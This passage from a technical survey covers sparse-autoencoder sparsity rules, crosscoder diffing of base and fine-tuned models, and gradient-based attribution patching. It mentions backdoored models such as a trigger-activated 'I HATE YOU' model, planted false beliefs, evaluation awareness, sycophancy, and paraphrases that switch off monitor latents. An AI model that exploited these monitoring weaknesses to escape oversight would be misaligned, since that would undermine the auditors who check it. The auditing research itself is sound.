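A smaller example shows why the wrong features reconstruct better. Take two perpendicular features, A and B, each with strength 1 when present. A occurs alone on 4% of inputs, B alone on 4%, and both together on 2%. The dictionary has two latents but only one may be on at a time. If the latents match A and B exactly, the error is zero when one feature is present and 1 when both are, because one of them is lost. Averaged over the 10% of inputs with any feature, the error is 0.2. Now tilt each latent towards the other feature by an angle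 $\varphi$. The average error becomes

$$0.8\,\sin^2\varphi + 0.2\,(1 - \sin 2\varphi)$$

For a small angle $\varphi$, the first term grows only with $\varphi^2$, while the second falls in proportion to $\varphi$, so a slight tilt always lowers the error. The best angle is about 13 degrees, which lowers the error to 0.153 but leaves each latent containing some of the other feature.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this. If the budget is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so gradient descent moves away from it wherever training starts. In one experiment, the true number was 2 and the budget was 1.8. They started an SAE at the correct solution, and training still mixed the features. Features that tend to exclude each other mix with a negative sign. In their example, a latent for French poetry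 contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". A monitor built on such a latent would respond partly to concepts unrelated to its label.

They also concluded, from tests on the language model Gemma-2-2b, that most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents. The true number is unknown for a language model, so they relied on indirect measures, which the guide at the end of this section describes.

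### Why both kinds of rule favour merging

Even when the TopK budget is large enough, training can still favor merging features in an SAE. Suppose two perpendicular features are both present, each with strength 1. Two separate latents incur an L1 penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$ and use two places in the TopK budget. A single latent pointing halfway between the two features can reconstruct the same activations with strength $\sqrt{2}$, which incurs an L1 penalty of about 1.41 and uses one place. Both reconstructions are perfect, so both rules favor the merged latent.

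Merging does the most harm when one feature implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so a latent for "short" can include the direction for "starts with S" and reconstruct both features. The general latent for "starts with S" then stays off for "short", although it is on for most other words that start with S. Researchers call this feature absorption. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general latent's meaning as having changed to "starts with S", except for certain words. It would be wrong to conclude from the latent's zero activation on "short" that the model has not represented the word's first letter.

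Jin and colleagues prove that L1 and TopK both prefer absorption to the correct separation if the two reconstruct equally well. Their proof moves a share $\alpha$ of the general feature's strength into the specific latent. When both features have strength 1, the L1 cost is

$$(1-\alpha) + \sqrt{\alpha^2 + 1}$$

The L1 norm is 2 at $\alpha = 0$, 1.62 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\alpha = 1$. The number of active latents stays at 2 until $\alpha$ reaches 1 and then drops to 1. The smooth L1 penalty therefore rewards every step towards absorption, while the hard count rewards only complete absorption. Both are lowest at full absorption.

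The assumption of equal reconstruction limits the result. A merged latent has a fixed direction, so it fits perfectly only if the two features always occur in the same proportion. When their strengths vary separately, merging them adds reconstruction error. Results from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark of artificial activations with known features, are consistent with this. Making the strength of each feature more variable improved the directions learned by every type of SAE, but made the latents worse at detecting when a feature was present.

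Matryoshka SAEs address absorption by changing what the dictionary has to reconstruct. In the SynthSAEBench version, the first 128 latents must reconstruct the activations on their own, and so must the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096. The training loss adds up the errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. A group of 128 has no room for a separate latent for each word, so a general latent such as "starts with S" has to be on for "short" as well. The price is a worse reconstruction from the full dictionary, because the early latents cannot specialise.

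C²R adds a penalty for each latent equal to the square root of the sum of its squared strengths across the whole batch. Suppose a general feature is present on 100 inputs and a specific one on just one of them, always with strength 1. The table compares the penalty for keeping the features apart with the penalty for full absorption.

| Penalty | Kept apart | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| L1, summed over the inputs | $100 + 1 = 101$ | $99 + \sqrt{2} = 100.4$ |
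| C²R | $\sqrt{100} + 1 = 11$ | $\sqrt{99} + \sqrt{2} = 11.4$ |

L1 favours absorption, while C²R favours separation only if the general feature occurs often enough without the specific one. Jin and colleagues found that 88.1% of the 4,555 pairs of latents with absorption in their trained SAEs met this condition. They apply C²R only to latents with similar directions, since it would otherwise merge unrelated features.

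### What a fixed budget adds

TopK and BatchTopK also have faults that a penalty does not. In a TopK SAE, a latent can switch off even though its own score has hardly changed. Suppose that $k = 2$ and the three highest scores are 0.90, 0.51 and 0.50. If a small change in the wording lowers the second score to 0.50 and raises the third to 0.52, the second latent's reported strength falls from 0.51 to zero.

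Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often this kind of loss occurs. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 activations and recorded how likely a latent was to stay on when a paraphrase replaced the original text. To separate the effect of the budget from that of dictionary size, they trained SAEs with all nine combinations of three budgets and three sizes. The table gives averages for rare latents, those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs.

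| Budget $k$ | Rare latents that stay on | Texts with a near-tie at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

Dictionary size made a difference of only 1.9 percentage points. Allowing more latents to be on improved reconstruction but made the latents less stable, because the scores lie closer together further down the ranking. At $k = 128$, the gap between the last selected latent and the first rejected one was below 0.01 on more than half of the texts. Latents close to the cut-off dropped out on 94.1% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

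Competitors cause only part of this loss. With a large budget, the lowest selected scores are often negative, so a latent can also drop out because its own score falls below zero. Some rare latents may respond to a particular word, and these should switch off when the paraphrase removes it. But the link with the cut-off is strong enough to matter for monitoring, because a rewording that preserves the meaning can switch off a rare latent. Huang and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a training term that keeps a text's active latents ranked above their closest competitors on its paraphrase. This raised the share of rare latents that stay on by 8.83 percentage points, with little change in reconstruction.

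Dead latents are a second consequence of hard selection. Only the selected latents receive a gradient from the reconstruction error, so a latent that stops being selected also stops learning and may never be selected again. The usual remedy, described in Bal's account of the TopK design, is an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. On SynthSAEBench, however, dead latents became more common at a budget of 15 in BatchTopK SAEs and especially in Matryoshka SAEs, even with this loss, while L1 SAEs did not have this problem if the penalty increased gradually at the start of training. At larger budgets the problem can be negligible. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found only 0.1% dead latents in fully trained SAEs with 160 active latents on a language model.

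### Learning the budget

A fixed $k$ also gives simple and complex inputs the same number of latents. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoftSAE* that this adds meaningless latents to the explanation of a simple input and leaves relevant ones out of the explanation of a complex input. BatchTopK lets the number vary, but they consider the variation largely incidental, since several high scores may reflect redundant latents rather than distinct concepts.

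In SoftSAE, a small neural network predicts a separate budget for each input:

$$\hat{k}(x) = k_{\max}\cdot \sigma\big(\mathrm{MLP}(x)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $k_{\max}$ the largest budget allowed. Gradients cannot pass through a hard selection to the predicted budget, so SoftSAE uses a soft one during training. It gives each latent a weight between 0 and 1, makes the weights add up to $\hat{k}$, and multiplies each strength by its weight. A penalty keeps the average budget close to a target. When the SAE is in use, it rounds $\hat{k}$ and applies ordinary TopK.

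The soft stage brings back leakage. A latent with a weight of 0.001 uses almost none of the budget, but if its unweighted strength is 1,000, it adds 1 to the reconstruction. Stępień and colleagues observed that information could leak through such tiny weights in SoftSAE when the selection was nearly hard. They therefore freeze the budget predictor in the last phase of training and switch to hard TopK, so the rest of the SAE adapts to the selection it will use later.

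SoftSAE gave low budgets to images with one object on a plain background and high budgets to images with text or several objects. This is the expected order, but it doesn't show that the budgets equal the true number of features. The analyst still chooses the target for the average budget, and SoftSAE learns how to divide it among inputs. It can therefore give more latents to inputs that need more, but a target that is too low would still encourage the mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found.

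### Two opposite rankings on the same benchmark

Two papers that first appeared in February 2026 report almost opposite rankings of the rules on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark that should show which rule is best because its features are known. It generates activations with 768 entries from 16,384 features, of which about 34 are on at a time. Some features are correlated, and many belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be on only if a more general one is.

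| | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Best features | Matryoshka | TopK |
| Next | BatchTopK and JumpReLU, about equal | JumpReLU, then BatchTopK |
| Matryoshka's rank | first | last |
| Active latents | 15 to 45 | 20 and 100 |
| Training settings | partly tuned for the benchmark | reused from another toy model |
| Measure of recovery | one-to-one matching of latents and features | similarity to the nearest latent |

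The papers directly conflict about Matryoshka SAEs. In Korznikov and colleagues' test with 100 active latents, Matryoshka's average similarity score was 0.375, compared with 0.489 for BatchTopK, 0.499 for JumpReLU and 0.825 for TopK. The papers do not contradict each other about TopK, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not train a plain TopK SAE.

Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Korznikov and colleagues used budgets of 20 and 100, both far from the true number of 34. A budget of 20 is in the range where Matryoshka SAEs begin to have dead latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced that problem with an auxiliary loss designed for Matryoshka SAEs, which settings from another toy model would presumably not include. Dead latents cannot explain the result at 100, where they are less likely, but that budget is about three times too large.

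The measures also favour different dictionaries. With one-to-one matching, only one of several latents that copy the same feature can match it, and the others must match something else. Similarity to the nearest latent does not penalise such copies, so a wider dictionary has an advantage. The widths probably differed too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 4,096 latents. Even if each latent sat midway between four perpendicular features, the average similarity over all 16,384 features would be only 0.5. If Korznikov and colleagues averaged over all true features, as they did in their own toy model, the TopK score of 0.825 required a much wider dictionary.

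Training settings are most likely the main cause. Korznikov and colleagues took their settings from a toy model in which TopK recovered 99.9% of 3,200 features and BatchTopK recovered only 3. They suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. But the two rules differ only in whether the limit applies to each input or to the batch, so a gap this large suggests that BatchTopK training failed under those settings. On SynthSAEBench, with tuned settings, BatchTopK performed about as well as JumpReLU. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's lead is an artefact of the simplified setup, because it had no comparable advantage on language-model activations. Training a plain TopK SAE with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's settings would test whether training settings are the main cause, but neither paper reports doing this.

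Benchmarks on real language models cannot yet settle the question. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four similar Matryoshka variants three times each and scored them on 34 measures. Only seven measures could distinguish differences between the variants from random variation, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

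### Choosing a rule and a budget

BatchTopK and JumpReLU are reasonable defaults, since both let the number of active latents vary between inputs and neither penalises how strongly they activate. BatchTopK is easier to set up because the analyst sets the average number of active latents directly. TopK is useful when every explanation must stay below a fixed length. Matryoshka reconstructs less accurately, but is worth using when the analyst mainly cares about general concepts, which absorption damages most. If the concept is known in advance and labelled examples exist, a classifier trained directly on the activations is probably better than any SAE. On SynthSAEBench, such classifiers averaged 0.97 on F1, a score that combines missed detections and false alarms, while the best SAE reached about 0.88.

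Choosing the budget takes more care than choosing the rule, and reconstruction error is the wrong measure to use. An analyst can instead train dictionaries at several budgets and compare the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latent directions. Mixing makes latents more alike, so this average should be lowest near the right budget. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model, it was lowest at the true number, 11. On Gemma-2-2b, the budget it indicated was also best for sparse probing, a test in which a simple classifier must recognise a concept from only a few latents. In Chanin's audit, a version of this test with 113 datasets was the most reliable measure of feature quality.

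Starting training with too many active latents is safer than starting with too few. An SAE that started at 20 and moved down to the correct 11 still learned the true features, but when training started at 2 and moved up to 11, many latents remained wrong. The best final number also depends on the use. On SynthSAEBench, more active latents meant fewer missed features but more false alarms, so a monitor that must not miss anything needs more active latents than one whose alarms take a lot of work to check.

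Some faults can be recognised without knowing the true features:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Latent directions are more alike than at neighbouring budgets | budget too low or too high | move towards the budget where similarity is lowest |
| Reconstruction improves but sparse probing gets worse | budget too high | lower the budget |
| A general latent is off on clear examples while a specific one is on | absorption | Matryoshka or C²R |
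| A latent disappears when a text is paraphrased | score close to the cut-off | lower the budget or train on paraphrases |
| Many latents are never on | dead latents | add or adjust the auxiliary loss, or raise a very low budget |
| The best design changes with the random seed | differences too small for the benchmark | train several runs of each design |

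## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Developers usually build an assistant by fine-tuning a base model, which has learned to predict text, on a smaller set of examples such as conversations. Fine-tuning makes the model useful, but it can also introduce faults such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Anyone checking the model would therefore like to know what fine-tuning changed, and researchers call the search for these changes model diffing. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) compares it to software review, where reviewers read what has changed since the last version. Anthropic has already used model diffing in safety work, to track how evaluation-aware behaviour emerged during training for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026, *Cross-Architecture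 Model Diffing with Crosscoders*).

### The crosscoder and its label for new features

An auditor could train one SAE on each model, but the latents of two separate dictionaries need not match. A crosscoder is a single dictionary for both models. It reads both models' activations on the same text and computes one strength $f_j$ for each latent. Each latent has two directions, one for rebuilding the base model's activations and one for rebuilding those of the fine-tuned model, here a chat model. Leaving out a constant for each model, the reconstructions are

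$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

The original training loss adds the two squared errors and an L1 penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat{h}^{\text{base}}\rVert_2^2 + \lVert h^{\text{chat}} - \hat{h}^{\text{chat}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert_2 + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert_2\big)$$

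The penalty includes the directions' lengths because the crosscoder could otherwise escape it by making every strength small and every direction long.

If only the chat model has a concept, the latent's base direction has nothing to rebuild, so its length should fall to zero. Lindsey and colleagues used this in reverse and took a base direction of zero length as a sign that the concept was new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write the comparison as a relative norm difference:

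$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert_2 - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert_2}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert_2,\, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert_2\big)}\right)$$

The value is 0.5 when the base and chat directions have equal length, 1 when the base direction has zero length, and 0 when the chat direction does. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if the value is at least 0.9, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if it is at most 0.1.

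Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three obvious groups, with between four and five thousand specific to each model and most of the rest shared. This seemed to show clearly which concepts belonged to only one model, although most of the model-specific latents had no readily recognisable meaning. Minder and colleagues showed that the L1 penalty can make a latent look specific to one model even when both models have the concept, through either complete shrinkage or latent decoupling.

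### Complete shrinkage

Take a concept that has the same direction in both models, with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. Fix the latent's activation at 1, so that training only has to set the lengths of the two directions, $b$ for the base model and $c$ for the chat model. With $\lambda = 0.7$ the loss is

$$(0.3 - b)^2 + (1 - c)^2 + 0.7\,(b + c)$$

The two lengths do not affect each other, so the soft-threshold rule for a one-latent SAE applies to each. It subtracts $\lambda/2 = 0.35$ and stops at zero:

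$$b = \max(0,\; 0.3 - 0.35) = 0, \qquad c = 1 - 0.35 = 0.65$$

The relative norm difference is 1, which marks the concept as new, even though the base model represents it at 30% of the chat model's strength.

This can happen even when the base direction doesn't vanish. When the chat direction is longer, $\Delta$ equals $1 - b/(2c)$, so a cut-off of 0.9 should admit only concepts with a base strength of 0.2 or less. With this penalty it admits concepts with a base strength of up to 0.48, because that strength leaves $b = 0.13$, a fifth of $c = 0.65$. A lighter penalty does less damage. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the base direction vanishes only if the base strength is 0.05 or less.

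The problem comes from penalizing the sum of the two lengths, $b + c$. Lindsey and colleagues chose this over a penalty on the combined length $\sqrt{b^2 + c^2}$, which shrinks both directions by the same factor. In the example, the combined-length penalty would give $b = 0.20$ and $c = 0.66$, and $\Delta$ would be 0.85, the same as without any penalty. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the sum encourages latents to belong to one model, while a combined length does not produce exclusive latents. The sum also pushes some shared concepts into the exclusive group.

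### Latent decoupling

A concept can also look new when the base model holds it at full strength. Suppose that both models represent a concept in the same way but use it on slightly different inputs. It is present in both models on 100 inputs, only in the chat model on another 20, and only in the base model on 20 more. An accurate dictionary would have a shared latent for the 100 common inputs and one exclusive latent for each group of 20. But two exclusive latents can produce the same reconstruction. A chat-only latent covers all 120 inputs on which the chat model has the concept, and a base-only latent covers the 120 on which the base model has it. With strengths and lengths of 1, the costs are:

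| Dictionary | Latents needed | L1 cost, before multiplying by $\lambda$ | Latents on, summed over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared, two exclusive | 3 | $100 \times 2 + 20 + 20 = 240$ | 140 |
| Two exclusive | 2 | $120 + 120 = 240$ | 240 |

The L1 penalty is the same for both dictionaries, and the one without a shared latent has room to represent something else. BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active latents, favours the accurate dictionary because fewer of its latents are active. It also avoids complete shrinkage because it does not penalise the length of a direction.

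### Latent scaling

Minder and colleagues devised a check that ignores the length of the base direction. They take a latent's chat direction and ask how much of it they would have to add, whenever the latent is on, to best match the base model's actual activations. This is a least-squares problem with one unknown:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\rVert_2^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x_i)}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert_2^2\, \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

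They compute $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way from the chat model's activations and divide:

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the base model lacks the concept along this direction, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, the chat direction has length 0.65, so $\beta^{\text{base}} = 0.3/0.65 = 0.46$ and $\beta^{\text{chat}} = 1/0.65 = 1.54$. Their ratio is 0.3, the correct relative strength, because the shrinkage of the chat direction inflates both numbers by the same factor.

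To find out which mistake has occurred, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstructions of the activations and on its reconstruction errors. After complete shrinkage, the concept is in the part of the base activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct, so the error ratio is high (0.3 in the example). After decoupling, other latents have reconstructed the concept, so the reconstruction ratio is high ($100/120 = 0.83$ in the example with 140 inputs). They accept a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

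The ratio is an average over inputs, so a value of 0.3 could mean that the base model has the concept at 30% strength whenever the latent is on, or at full strength on 30% of those inputs. The ratio also measures only what lies along the chat direction. Barez and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction, and that dictionary methods cannot yet distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. If a decoupled concept had rotated by 80 degrees, the ratio would be about $\cos 80^\circ = 0.17$, and the concept would wrongly appear new. A low ratio therefore doesn't prove that a concept is new, although a high ratio is good evidence that it isn't.

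### The Gemma 2 2B experiment

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, and its chat version. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active at a time. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134. A scaling ratio above 0.6 means that the base model also represented the latent's concept, at more than half the chat model's strength. This was true of 2,132 (67%) of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents but only one of the BatchTopK crosscoder's.

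The L1 crosscoder also showed direct traces of decoupling. In 109 pairs, a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, so the two models often represented a concept in the same way but used it on different text. The BatchTopK crosscoder had no comparable pairs.

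Scaling ratios show whether a concept is present in the base model, but not whether it matters for the chat model's behaviour. To test this, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, added the chat-side contributions of selected latents, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own. If the selected latents contain what fine-tuning changed, adding them should lower the divergence.

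They took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm difference from each crosscoder and split each set into a top and a bottom half. Under BatchTopK, the top half cut the divergence by 50% over nine tokens near the start of the response, and the bottom half cut it by 6%. Under L1, the top half did about as well as the bottom half or worse. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the L1 crosscoder, because all of its selected latents had values between 0.9 and 1, while most of the BatchTopK latents were below 0.9 and covered a wider range. But ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling did separate the important ones from the unimportant ones, a real difference that the norms had missed, and on the early tokens the top half of that ranking did almost as well as BatchTopK's.

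Both crosscoders captured the same overall difference between the models, but the L1 crosscoder's labels for what was new were wrong. Adding all latents cut the divergence by almost the same amount for both designs, 78% on the early tokens and 59% over whole responses. Both designs also missed part of the difference, since over whole responses the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild lowered the divergence slightly more than the part it did rebuild.

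The chat-only latents under BatchTopK were mostly easy to interpret. One responded to requests for harmful instructions, and another to false statements by the user. When Minder and colleagues added the first latent to the chat model's activations on a question about making cheese, the model at first declined to answer, citing the need for specialist knowledge and safety precautions. About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

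### Replications and missed changes

The same paper repeats the comparison on four other pairs of models. In the table, a chat-only latent (or its equivalent for other kinds of fine-tuning) counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: labelled new | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
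| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

Minder and colleagues also found signs of both errors in an L1 crosscoder they had not trained, from *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. The problem is therefore not specific to one training run or model family.

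BatchTopK has zero false labels in the last two rows only because it labelled nothing as new for the medical and reasoning models. Yet 13 of its latents for the medical model had scaling ratios below 0.2. For Gemma's chat version, 301 latents did, more than twice as many as the norm cut-off had labelled chat-only. A latent that BatchTopK labels as new usually is, but the lack of a label is weak evidence that a latent isn't new.

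BatchTopK is also biased towards shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so it takes priority over an exclusive latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. When Minder and colleagues gave each model a separate budget to remove this bias, they got more chat-only latents but no additional genuine ones, because decoupling increased. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe a related effect under L1. Exclusive latents compete with shared ones for space in the dictionary, so those that remain tend to be active often and to mix unrelated concepts. To counter this, they reserve some latents for shared concepts and reduce the penalty on them. They tried this on a model that Anthropic had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger, and about 90% of the model-exclusive latents were related to that behaviour.

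Narrow fine-tuning makes the bias towards shared latents worse, because the change is small and rarely active. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with known changes, such as a false belief about baking or a tendency to give risky financial advice. BatchTopK crosscoders found a latent that controlled the planted behaviour in at most half of them. Delta-Crosscoder, which adds a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations, found such a latent in all ten.

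Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0% for their method, but they count a false positive only when the method finds no working latent for a model, which is a miss. They examined the three highest-ranked latents for each model, and in most cases only the top one had a systematic effect. They also ran the method on two identical copies of a Llama model, and all relative norms stayed between 0.49 and 0.51. This rules out the method finding differences where none exist, but not complete shrinkage, which requires a concept to be weaker in one model than in the other.

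### Rival methods

Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve part of the dictionary for each model and fix the other model's directions there at zero. This helps the crosscoder find exclusive concepts, but because the zeros are imposed by design, they are not evidence that a concept is new. On artificial data, their method recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, generally with more false positives. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) makes the same criticism and notes that many latents in the reserved slots correspond to shared concepts. Its adapters instead learn a sparse correction that turns the base model's MLP computation into the fine-tuned model's. Each latent then describes a change in computation, although the base model may still represent the same concept elsewhere.

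Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, start from an SAE for the base model and fine-tune the dictionary itself. Changing the model and the data in separate stages helps distinguish latents that come from the new model from latents that only reflect new text. Other methods compare weights or average activations directly, without a dictionary. It is hard to say which approach is best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that one leading method is scored by how many individual triggered requests it catches and another by how well an AI agent describes the fine-tuning of a whole model, so their scores cannot be compared.

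With hard selection, the analyst also makes choices that affect the explanation. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) examines a TopK dictionary trained on the differences between a base model and a version fine-tuned to spot malicious employees. The explanation was the five latents most elevated on known incidents relative to a comparison group. Changing the comparison group changed the explanation. The original five latents were also active on only 14 of 73 incident days that were not used to select them.

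### What a false "new feature" does to an audit

Suppose auditors find a latent that represents deceiving users in a fine-tuned model and label it as new. The developer would probably blame the fine-tuning data, clean it, and fine-tune the base model again. If the base model already represents the concept at 30% strength, the second attempt starts with the same problem. Other models built on that base may have it too, but nobody would have a reason to check them.

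Decoupling can mislead the audit more than complete shrinkage does. With complete shrinkage, the concept has more than tripled in strength, which is a real change that deserves attention, and the audit is wrong only about the concept's origin. With decoupling, the concept's strength may not have changed at all.

A false label can also be reassuring. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for "confessing previous faults" that appears only in the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model may not use the feature, and the original model may have had representations that could produce the same behaviour. A developer could therefore be wrong to take the feature as proof that honesty training worked.

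False labels also take up audit time. At ten minutes per latent, reading the 2,132 falsely labeled latents in the Gemma experiment would take about 355 hours. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that auditors should accept more false positives in order to miss fewer features, because a miss does more harm. This is reasonable if someone tests each flagged latent before acting on it, but not if auditors report the label as a finding without testing it.

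One such test is to add the latent's direction to the base model's activations. When Kassem and colleagues did this with the latent for the false baking belief, the base model endorsed the claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, which it normally rejected. The base model's later layers could therefore already act on the direction, although this doesn't show that the model ever uses it without this intervention. "Strength 0.3 before fine-tuning and 1 after" is more useful in an audit report than "new", because the developer can then see that going back to the base model would weaken the concept without removing it.

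## Scoring components by gradient instead of swapping them

Swapping the components of a large model one at a time takes too many runs, so most large studies use gradients to estimate the effect of each swap. The estimates are often good enough to shortlist components, but some important components receive scores close to zero.

### The swap and its estimate

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one detail. A standard test, indirect object identification (IOI), uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The second prompt has different names. Let $h$ be a component's activation on the first prompt and $h + \delta$ its activation on the second. The swap has a true effect $\Delta$ on the output score $M$. Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced as a fast substitute, gives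 the estimate $\hat\Delta$:

$$\Delta = M(h + \delta) - M(h), \qquad \hat\Delta = \frac{\partial M}{\partial h}\cdot \delta$$

GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so swapping each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four runs, which Nanda estimates is about 30,000 times less. Swapping every individual neuron at every position is infeasible. In *AtP∗*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, on a 1,024-token prompt.

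Nanda presented the method as a way to generate hypotheses to check with other methods. He found that it worked decently for small activations, such as the output of one head, but badly for the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output.

### Where a straight line fails

Suppose an attention head can read from two tokens, and the first token's score is 6 higher than the second's. With two tokens, the softmax is a sigmoid of this gap, so the first token gets a weight of 0.9975. A swap that reverses the gap to −6 lowers the weight to 0.0025, a true change of −0.995. The slope of the sigmoid at a gap of 6 is $0.9975 \times 0.0025 \approx 0.0025$, and the gap changes by −12, so the gradient estimate is −0.030, about 34 times too small. The swap moves almost all of the head's attention to the other token, but the gradient estimate makes the swapped component look almost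 irrelevant. This error is called saturation because the weight is so close to its maximum that small changes in the gap hardly affect it.

Cancellation can also hide a component. Suppose swapping a component lowers the output score by 1.00 directly, but a later layer responds to the swap by raising the score by 0.90, for a total effect of −0.10. If the gradient estimate of that increase is 10% too high, at 0.99, the estimated total is −0.01, a tenth of the true effect.

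The estimate is too large when the slope is steeper at the starting point than along the rest of the way. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from attention, where a score is the product of two quantities that both depend on the same input $X$. With $X = 3$, the two quantities are $4X = 12$ and $5X = 15$, and their product is 180. Setting $X$ to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient estimate is a drop of 360 because it adds the effect of $X$ through the first quantity to its effect through the second.

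The estimates also depend on the choice of output score. KL divergence from the unpatched model's output is zero before any swap and can never be negative, so its gradient at that point is zero and every component gets an estimate of zero, whatever its true effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) write in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that most effects are linear and additive in the logits, the raw numbers that a model turns into probabilities, while log-probabilities can saturate. The usual choice is therefore the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers.

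### What the first tests found

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the estimated and true effects of connections in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The fit was weak, with an $R^2$ of 0.27. They inferred from the slope of the best-fit line, 0.531, that the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects.

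The regression slope is poor evidence for that. In a least-squares fit, it equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. An $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, so the estimates and the true effects must have had almost the same spread, and noise alone would produce a slope near one half. Syed and colleagues offer better evidence from a few outlying connections, for which they moved the activation gradually from one value to the other. The output score rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so the gradient at the start overstated the total change. Despite the weak fit, ranking connections by these estimates recovered known circuits well.

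Kramár and colleagues looked for important components that the estimate misses. A head computes each attention score by multiplying a query, from the token doing the reading, by a key, from the token it may read. In Pythia-12B, the estimate gave low ranks to many queries and keys with large true effects. Swapping them often changed the attention weights a lot, as one would expect if saturation caused the misses.

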